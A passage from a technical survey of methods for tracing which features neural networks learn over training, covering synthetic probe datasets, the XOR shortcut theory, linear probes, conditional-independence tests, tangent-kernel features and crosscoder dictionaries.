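$$w\propto m,\qquad\text{and later with}\qquad w\propto \Sigma^{-1}m .$$

For example, let $m=(1,1)$, and let the two coordinates be uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4. The weights first point along $(1,1)$ and then turn towards $(1,0.25)$, because the second coordinate is noisier. Higher-order statistics affect the direction only after that. The boundary between the classes is a straight line throughout, so a network can use more complex statistics without computing a more complex function.

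Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks on real images and tested them on synthetic ones during training, so their copies are probe datasets. They wanted each copy to match the chosen statistics of a class and otherwise be as random as possible, and made three main kinds:

- For first-order copies, they drew every pixel value independently from the values that this pixel takes in the class.
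- For second-order copies, they sampled from a Gaussian with the means and covariances of the class.
- For copies that also keep pixel values within their valid range, they adjusted a whole set of images by gradient descent until its statistics matched, while keeping the images as varied as possible. They made second-order and third-order versions.

They also edited real images of one class to have the statistics of another. If $\mu_P,\Sigma_P$ are the mean and covariance of the original class and $\mu_Q,\Sigma_Q$ those of the new one, the smallest such edit is

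$$T(x)=A(x-\mu_P)+\mu_Q,\qquad A=\Sigma_P^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_P^{-1/2}.$$

For a single pixel, $A$ is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose the pixel has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in aircraft images, and a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in frog images. Then $A=0.2/0.1=2$, and a value of 0.8 in an aircraft image becomes $2\times(0.8-0.7)+0.4=0.6$. The edited image is labelled "frog", although the aircraft often remains visible.

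Belrose and colleagues trained modern convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 for about 65,000 steps. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on the first-order copies than on the second-order ones. Early in training, some networks on some datasets classified the first-order copies more accurately than real validation images. On images edited to have another class's means and covariances, the convolutional networks predicted the new class more than 40% of the time after about 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the synthetic and edited images then declined, often to below chance.

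Competing outlines can explain this decline on the edited images. A network that has learned to recognise the outline of an aircraft will classify the image as "aircraft", which counts as an error. The fully synthetic copies have no competing outlines, but those for CIFAR-10 look nothing like their classes. Accuracy on them could have declined because the network stopped using the low-order statistics, or because its newer features respond unpredictably to images without objects. Fully synthetic copies of handwritten digits remain recognisable, and accuracy on them hardly declined.

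The order in which networks learn statistics does not show whether they learn robust features first, because a difference in means can be robust or not, depending on its size. Suppose two class averages differ by $m$, and a linear feature measures where an image lies along the line between them. The feature's average agreement with the label is $\lVert m\rVert/2$, and an attack of $\ell_2$ length $\epsilon$ lowers this by $\epsilon$. If the averages differ by 0.1 in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, then $\lVert m\rVert/2\approx2.8$, and an attack of length 0.5 leaves most of the agreement intact. If they differ by 0.01, the same attack makes the average agreement negative.

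### Copies of text

In text, low-order statistics correspond to the frequencies of short sequences of tokens (words or parts of words). Belrose and colleagues prove that the two are mathematically equivalent if each token is represented as a list of zeros with a single 1. They generated text that preserves only the frequencies of single tokens, and text in which each token depends only on the one before it. They then measured how well checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models from 2023, predicted both kinds of text.

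The models reached their best predictions on single-token text before they did on pair-based text. For both kinds, the loss reached a low point after 64 to 256 steps, then rose until about step 1,000. In the larger models it then fell again, which did not happen in the image experiments. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second fall to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from earlier parts of the same text. The largest model began to predict later tokens in pair-based text better than earlier ones only after step 8,000.

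A language model's probe score can improve because the model adapts to the probe text while reading it. An experimenter can detect this by plotting the loss separately for early and late positions in the text.

### A theory in which the shortcut comes first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case where a network must learn a second-order feature while a misleading first-order one is available. Each input has $d$ coordinates equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y=-x_1x_2$, the XOR of the first two coordinates. The third coordinate, $x_3$, is a shortcut that usually predicts the label. It equals $y$ in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples and $-y$ in the rest. The remaining coordinates are noise.

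The two classes have different averages in $x_3$ but the same averages in $x_1$ and $x_2$, so only the covariance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ reveals the XOR. If networks learn low-order statistics first, they should learn the shortcut, $x_3$, before the XOR.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a two-layer network does this. From the first steps, the gradient pushes every neuron's weight on $x_3$ in a consistent direction. The part of each neuron that could detect the XOR also grows by a constant factor per step, but its head start is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The shortcut soon determines nearly all answers. As in Li and Li's model, the gradient then shrinks, which suppresses the XOR feature's growth.

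The main theorem requires the exceptions to be very rare, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$. Accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong, even when the network trains for long enough that it would have learned the XOR if the shortcut were absent. The proof that the network learns the shortcut first does not need this condition.

When exceptions stay common, the evidence comes from simulations with $d=100$ and from a simplified analysis of one neuron. In the simulations, the network eventually learned the XOR without forgetting the shortcut, and separate groups of neurons carried the two features. In the simplified analysis, the shortcut weight settles at $\sqrt{\gamma^*}$ with $\gamma^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. From then on, the XOR weight needs a time

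$$\tau^*=\frac{\log\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\big)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}$$

to catch up, where $w_0$ is its value at the start of this period and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With $w_0=0.001$, this gives about 17 if a quarter of the examples are exceptions and about 84 if only 1% are. An experimenter who stops training too early could conclude that the network never learns the XOR.

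The examples where the shortcut is wrong play the same role as the conflict pictures, so a low score on them may reflect only competition between the shortcut and the XOR. Testing the XOR by itself would require setting $x_3$ to zero, a value the network has never seen.

### Passages with two known features

We know in advance which feature is simpler in the XOR model, but with text it is hard to say whether a passage's language is a simpler feature than the presence of computer code. In 2026, researchers working with language models therefore measured which of two features a classifier follows when both predict the label in training.

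They chose 37 features with two values each, including Spanish or English, code or prose, hedged or confident, and false or accurate. For every usable pair of features, they had one language model write passages with all four combinations of values. The topics came from a shared pool, so the topic did not predict the class. A second model labelled each feature separately to check that the passage had the intended values. A short program added a few features, such as spelling with digits in place of letters.

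A classifier then learned to separate two of the four combinations, for example Spanish code from English prose. The experimenters tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features disagree. For features $A$ and $B$, let $\Delta_{AB}$ be the average log-odds with which the classifier follows $A$ instead of $B$ on these test passages. They gave each feature a strength $s$, chosen by least squares over all the pairs so that

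$$s_A-s_B\approx\Delta_{AB}.$$

To use invented numbers, if language beats code by 2.5 and code beats accuracy by 1.5, the strengths predict that language will beat accuracy by about 4.

The experimenters predicted which feature in a pair would win, using strengths fitted without that pair. They were right for 92.4% of pairs when they trained the whole language model as the classifier, and for 96.5% when they fitted only a linear probe to its activations. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, and lying and flattery were among the weakest. But the strengths from the two methods were only weakly correlated, so a feature's strength also depends on how the classifier is trained.

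A single strength score per feature does not account for every result. The classifier followed mood after learning to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but it followed confidence after learning to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones. The experimenters did not review their code in detail, and they expect that at least one of their conclusions is wrong. They measured strength only after training, but testing the same passages at each checkpoint could show when one feature overtakes the other.

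### Choosing between designed and inverted sets

Designed sets are better when the experimenter can name and vary the feature being studied. For example, to find out whether a network learns colour before shape, one can randomise colour so that it no longer predicts the label. With inverted images, the experimenter has to infer which features remain.

Even so, the designer may not know every feature in the images. A triangle that fits inside a square covers at most half the square's area. In a set of coloured shapes, the number of coloured pixels may therefore partly predict the shape, and a network could score above chance by measuring area. Drawing all shapes with the same area would prevent this. For text, the labels cover only the chosen features, and the model that writes the passages may add others, such as a more formal tone in the Spanish ones.

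Matched statistics have a similar limit. A Gaussian copy of one CIFAR-10 class requires about 4.7 million variances and covariances, which the experimenter must estimate from 5,000 training images. No distribution can match the statistics of the data up to third order or higher and have zero for all the statistics above that order. Refinetti and colleagues therefore used image-generating networks to make their more realistic copies, and they don't know exactly how the third- and fourth-order statistics of those copies compare with those of the real images.

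Inverted images are usually closer to natural photographs than coloured shapes or Gaussian noise are. A network trained on photographs may respond to shapes or noise in ways that reveal little about how it classifies photographs. Many researchers avoid this problem by also training the network on designed data, but their results then describe that network and that data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies of simplicity bias used partly synthetic data because features are easier to define there. Edited photographs, such as those of Belrose and colleagues, are a compromise because they stay close to real images while the experimenter controls what changes.

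Inversion has a clear advantage when nobody knows which features matter, as with the non-robust features of CIFAR-10. Matched statistics can capture unknown features that depend only on the chosen statistics, but they do not show which features those are.

An experimenter can combine the two approaches by adding a known feature to real photographs before any training. For example, they could add a different faint pattern, of size 2/255, to the images in each CIFAR-10 class, train a standard and an adversarially trained encoder on the result, and invert both. To check whether each encoder uses the patterns, they can reverse them in test images and count how many answers change. If the standard encoder uses them, its inverted images should contain the pattern of the target's class. Images from the adversarially trained encoder should not, unless that encoder uses the patterns too. Because the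 experimenter knows each pattern exactly, they can use a weighted sum of the pixels to measure how much of it the inversion copied.

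## Checking the result with measures that need no probe dataset

Every probe dataset, inverted or designed, consists of images that differ from the training data. Several other measures use only ordinary images, so unfamiliar or leaky images can't distort them. One is the attack success rate over training. The others use the network's activations, predictions or gradients. These measures have weaknesses too, but mostly different ones, so a probe curve is more convincing when another measure changes along with it.

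### Linear probes across layers

Following a training run with linear probes means fitting a new probe to each layer at each checkpoint. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so a difference between two checkpoints cannot come from one probe getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

Alain and Bengio placed probes throughout a small network for MNIST. Before any training, the random layers alone lowered the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. A probe at a later checkpoint has to beat this baseline before its accuracy is evidence of learning. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, and rose only once on the way, by one percentage point. To keep these probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image.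 If they did this at the input too, the first probe received only the average red, green and blue values.

Later layers cannot contain more information about the label than the input does, so the falling error shows that the network rearranges this information into a form a linear classifier can use.

Linear probes can show which layer carries a feature, even if the feature does not affect the output. If a checkpoint scores at chance on a robust probe set, the experimenter could use ordinary photographs to fit a linear regression from each layer's activations to the outputs of an adversarially trained encoder. If the regression works much better than it does for an untrained network, the layers carry the robust features, and something other than their absence caused the low score. The experimenter should fit the regression within each class, because robust and non-robust features both predict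 the label, and a regression across classes could predict the robust encoder's outputs from non-robust features alone.

### When a network uses a feature it can extract

A decodable feature may have no influence on the output, as Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks showed. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether two quantities predict which features a network will use. They considered a target feature that determines the label and a spurious feature that usually occurs with the target. One quantity is the evidence against the spurious feature, measured as the share of training examples that have it without the target.

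The other quantity is how easily the network can extract each feature, which Lovering and colleagues measured by description length. This is the number of bits needed to send a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block the receiver trains a classifier on everything received so far and uses it to predict the next block. A label that the classifier gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so a feature that the classifier learns quickly has a short description. Lovering and colleagues trained the whole network as the classifier, so they measured how fast the network learns a feature, which a linear readout can't show.

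In Lovering and colleagues' synthetic task, the inputs were sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target feature was the presence of a 1, describing it took about 290 bits for 200,000 examples. The network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples, about 200, contained a 2 without the target. When the target was that the first and last numbers match, describing it took about 398,000 bits. That is about twice as many bits as guessing would take, because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfit. The network kept relying on the 2 even when many examples contradicted it. Lovering and colleagues found the same relationship in 20 sets of English sentences, using language models such as BERT and GPT-2.

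In ordinary photographs, robust and non-robust features nearly always indicate the same label, so the data contain little evidence against either. If the result carries over to images, the network should favour whichever kind it extracts more easily. Adversarial training provides evidence against non-robust features by showing the network images in which they indicate the wrong class. Lovering and colleagues say that a model "uses" a feature to mean only that its predictions are consistent with the feature, and they make no causal claim.

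### Testing predictions for conditional independence

An accurate network's predictions correlate with every useful feature, whether or not the network uses it, because both correlate with the label. Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, remove this shared cause by comparing images with the same label. For a feature $X$, a label $Y$ and the predictions $\hat Y_t$ at training step $t$, they test the hypothesis

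$$\hat Y_t \perp\!\!\!\perp X \mid Y,$$

which means that, within each class, the predictions do not vary with the feature. If a test rejects this, they count the feature as used. For example, a network that detects melanoma may recognise melanomas with irregular borders more often than those with smooth ones.

No single test of this kind is reliable for every distribution, so Penzel and colleagues use the majority result of three tests, each with a significance threshold of 0.01. In one experiment, a small network learned a task with 100 input features, two of which mattered. At the start, the tests identified 26 features as used, because a random network's output depends a little on many inputs. The number fell to three while accuracy stayed level for about 20 epochs, and to two after epoch 45. A probe score starts near chance and rises as a network learns, so it can rise while the number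 of used features falls.

They also trained two networks on more than 33,000 images of skin lesions, one from random weights and one pretrained on ImageNet. Both ended up using about 60% of twelve chosen features, including the colour of the lesion and known biases such as the patient's age. But the pretrained network seemed to rely more on irregular borders, and the one trained from random weights on small structures visible under magnification. This method can also test for age, which is difficult with a probe set because it is hard to build an image in which only the patient's age predicts the diagnosis.

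The tests can produce false positives. When a network learned to tell threes from eights, one of the three tests counted nearly all 20 features as used throughout training. A network that uses only one of two correlated features can also appear to use both, which is why Penzel and colleagues do not call their results causal. The tests also miss a feature the network uses if that feature never varies within a class. In the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, a zero appears above every car, so the tests could not detect that a network relies entirely on the digit.

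For robust features, $X$ could be the score that an adversarially trained network gives to one class. The experimenter could then run the tests on ordinary photographs at every checkpoint.

### How much a simpler model explains

Another way to describe a checkpoint is to compare its predictions with those of a model whose features are better understood. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's performance a linear classifier explains. Let $F$ be the network's prediction, $L$ the linear classifier's and $Y$ the label. The mutual information $I(F;Y)$ is the number of bits that $F$ provides about $Y$. Their measure, the performance correlation, is

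$$\mu_Y(F;L)=I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid L),$$

where the last term is what $F$ still adds for someone who already knows $L$.

Suppose the network and the linear classifier are each right on 75% of images from two equally common classes. Each provides 0.189 bits. If they make the same mistakes, the network adds nothing to the linear classifier, so the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance. If their mistakes are independent within each class, the two together provide 0.332 bits. Then $\mu=0.189+0.189-0.332=0.046$ bits, and the linear classifier explains about 24% of the network's performance.

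Nakkiran and colleagues trained convolutional networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Until a network matched the linear classifier's accuracy, the linear classifier explained most of its performance. For CIFAR-10 animals against objects, the share at that point was 80%, compared with 31% for a random classifier of the same accuracy. For the first five CIFAR-10 classes against the last five, the shares were 74% and 2%. (The main text assigns the 80% and 31% to this second task, but the appendix is more likely to be right. The best linear classifier for it is only about 58% accurate, and a random classifier that weak could explain only about 2–3%.)

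The second result needs some caution, because several linear classifiers perform equally well on that task. Nakkiran and colleagues chose one by fitting it to the network's predictions, which makes a high share more likely. Still, the existence of any linear classifier that matches the network so well is informative.

After this early phase, the explained part stayed level, even when the network eventually fit its training images completely. The network had therefore kept what it learned first. Belrose and colleagues found that accuracy on images with only low-order statistics often fell below chance later in training. The two studies used different networks and different simple features, but together they suggest that accuracy on a probe dataset can fall without the network forgetting what it learned.

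A linear classifier can use robust or non-robust features, so these results do not show which kind the network learns first. The experimenter could replace it with an adversarially trained classifier and track how much of each checkpoint's performance on ordinary test images the new classifier explains. Some images are easy for every network, which would raise the explained share whatever features the networks use. Repeating the measurement with a standard-trained classifier of the same accuracy would show how large this effect is.

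### Features from the tangent kernel

A probe set lumps many features into one score, while a method based on a network's gradients can list them separately. For an output $f(x;w)$ with weights $w$, the neural tangent kernel is

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x;w)^\top\,\nabla_w f(x';w).$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on $x'$ changes the network's output for $x$. In the limit of an infinitely wide network with a small learning rate, the kernel stays constant during training, and a formula can describe the whole training run.

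Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, use this formula to split the trained network into features. They compute the kernel for every pair of training images $\mathcal X$, which gives a matrix with eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. With $\mathcal Y$ for the training labels, each eigenvector defines a feature

$$f^{(i)}(x)=\lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,\mathcal X)^\top v_i\,v_i^\top\mathcal Y,$$

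and the sum of these features is the trained network's output. During training, the remaining error along $v_i$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A feature whose eigenvalue is 100 times larger is therefore learned 100 times faster.

Tsilivis and Kempe treated each feature as a classifier and measured its accuracy on clean images and under a one-step attack. On CIFAR-10 cars and aircraft, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, while many useful features with smaller eigenvalues were not. The pattern was similar for several architectures and for MNIST. In this limit, standard training therefore learns robust features first.

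The constant-kernel result agrees with Benz and colleagues but conflicts with Li and Li's growth equations. With a constant kernel, the speed at which each feature is learned is fixed before training starts. In Li and Li's model, a coefficient grows faster as it gets larger, so numerous weak patches can push the non-robust feature ahead. Networks of ordinary width trained at a high learning rate change their kernels substantially, so the constant-kernel result may not apply to them.

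Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on the definition. Tsilivis and Kempe count a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack is clearly above zero. With two classes, a feature that classifies 30% of attacked images correctly meets their definition but not that of Ilyas and colleagues, which requires the feature to agree with the label on average.

Tsilivis and Kempe also tried building classifiers from only the most robust of these features. They report in their supplement that this gave some robustness for cars and aircraft, but on ten-class MNIST they could not get both good accuracy and robustness. The robust features that standard training provides may therefore not be enough for a robust classifier.

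For networks of ordinary size, Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel itself. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed more than in standard training but settled after a few epochs, and its 20 largest eigenvalues gained a larger share of the total. They interpret this as a shift towards robust features, although they had established the link between large eigenvalues and robustness only for constant kernels.

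### Dictionaries of activations

Tangent-kernel features require a lot of computation for large networks, so researchers who study language models use learned dictionaries instead. The usual kind is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is a candidate feature, and the experimenter looks at the inputs that activate it most to find out what it responds to.

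Comparing dictionaries across checkpoints is harder. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint and matches features between consecutive checkpoints to maximize the total correlation between their activations on the same inputs. The number of early features that survive to the end can then be counted. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) objects that this matching is error-prone because dictionaries learn partly different features even when only their random seeds differ. A feature may seem to disappear only because the next dictionary missed it. Training two dictionaries with different seeds on the same checkpoint would show how often this happens. If only 70% of their features match, a 68% match between consecutive checkpoints is little evidence that the network's features changed.

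*Learning to Read Out* avoids the matching by fitting one dictionary, called a crosscoder, to all checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) also used crosscoders in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* and found that most features begin to form around the same point in training, while more complex ones appear later.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied the method to grammar. They studied three language models with about a billion weights each, from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families. For checkpoints $c$ with activations $x_c$, their crosscoder computes

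$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x_c+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat x_c=W^{c}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f+b^{c}_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. All checkpoints share the feature values $f$, but each has its own decoder $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^c$ to reconstruct its activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, and the activations came from the middle of the model.

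To find out which features matter, they used sentences where one next word is grammatical and another is not, as with singular and plural verbs. The indirect effect $\mathrm{IE}_i^c$ of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$ is the amount by which setting that feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct word. They estimated it from gradients and compared checkpoints by each one's share:

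$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^c=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}.$$

In Pythia, accuracy on these sentences rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion, but the features kept changing. The table lists the shares of four of these features.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
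|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied more on features for particular word fragments, and later it relied more on features for grammatical categories. In the multilingual model BLOOM, shared features replaced features for single languages, though much of what Hindi shared with other languages was punctuation. A probe set for grammar would not have revealed these changes, because its curve would have been flat after 4 billion tokens.

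The shares do not show how large an effect is, so Bayazit and colleagues first selected the features with the strongest effects. Because the shares use absolute values, they also do not show whether a feature helps at one checkpoint and does harm at another. Effects estimated from gradients may not be causal, and people had to interpret the features by hand. The choice of checkpoints also matters, and features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret. Timing is less of a concern, because *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs, finds that language models pass through similar learning phases at similar times across random seeds and sizes, apart from a few unstable runs.

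Crosscoder features are also only approximations, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* warns against treating them as ground truth. Computing time is less of an obstacle at this scale. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that comparing three checkpoints takes about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor, but they expect difficulties with models above 7 billion weights.

The same approach could work for image classifiers. A dictionary feature is a function from an input to a number, so the experimenter could measure its usefulness, attack it, and classify it as robust or non-robust. The attack would be simpler with a separate dictionary for each checkpoint than with a crosscoder, which computes its features from all checkpoints at once.

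### Choosing a measure

If the probe dataset is in doubt, the best measures to add are those computed on ordinary test images, such as the attack success rate and the share of performance that an adversarially trained classifier explains. For example, if the robust probe score jumps at epoch 5 and the explained share rises at the same time, an artefact in the probe images is an unlikely cause. If no other measure changes, the experimenter should return to the leakage tests or use a shared-invariance measure to check whether the network has only become more like the reference.

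When it is unclear whether a network relies on a feature, the choice of check depends on the probe-dataset score. If the score is low, linear probes can show whether the feature is missing from the layers or present without affecting the output. If the score is high, conditional-independence tests can show whether predictions on real images vary with the feature. To establish that the output depends on the feature, the experimenter has to intervene, for example by setting a dictionary feature to zero and rerunning the network rather than estimating the effect from gradients.

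Tangent kernels are better for finding features that nobody has named in advance when the network is small and the task is simple, and dictionaries are better for larger networks. Either method can suggest a feature to study. The experimenter can then design a probe set for that feature and follow it through every checkpoint.
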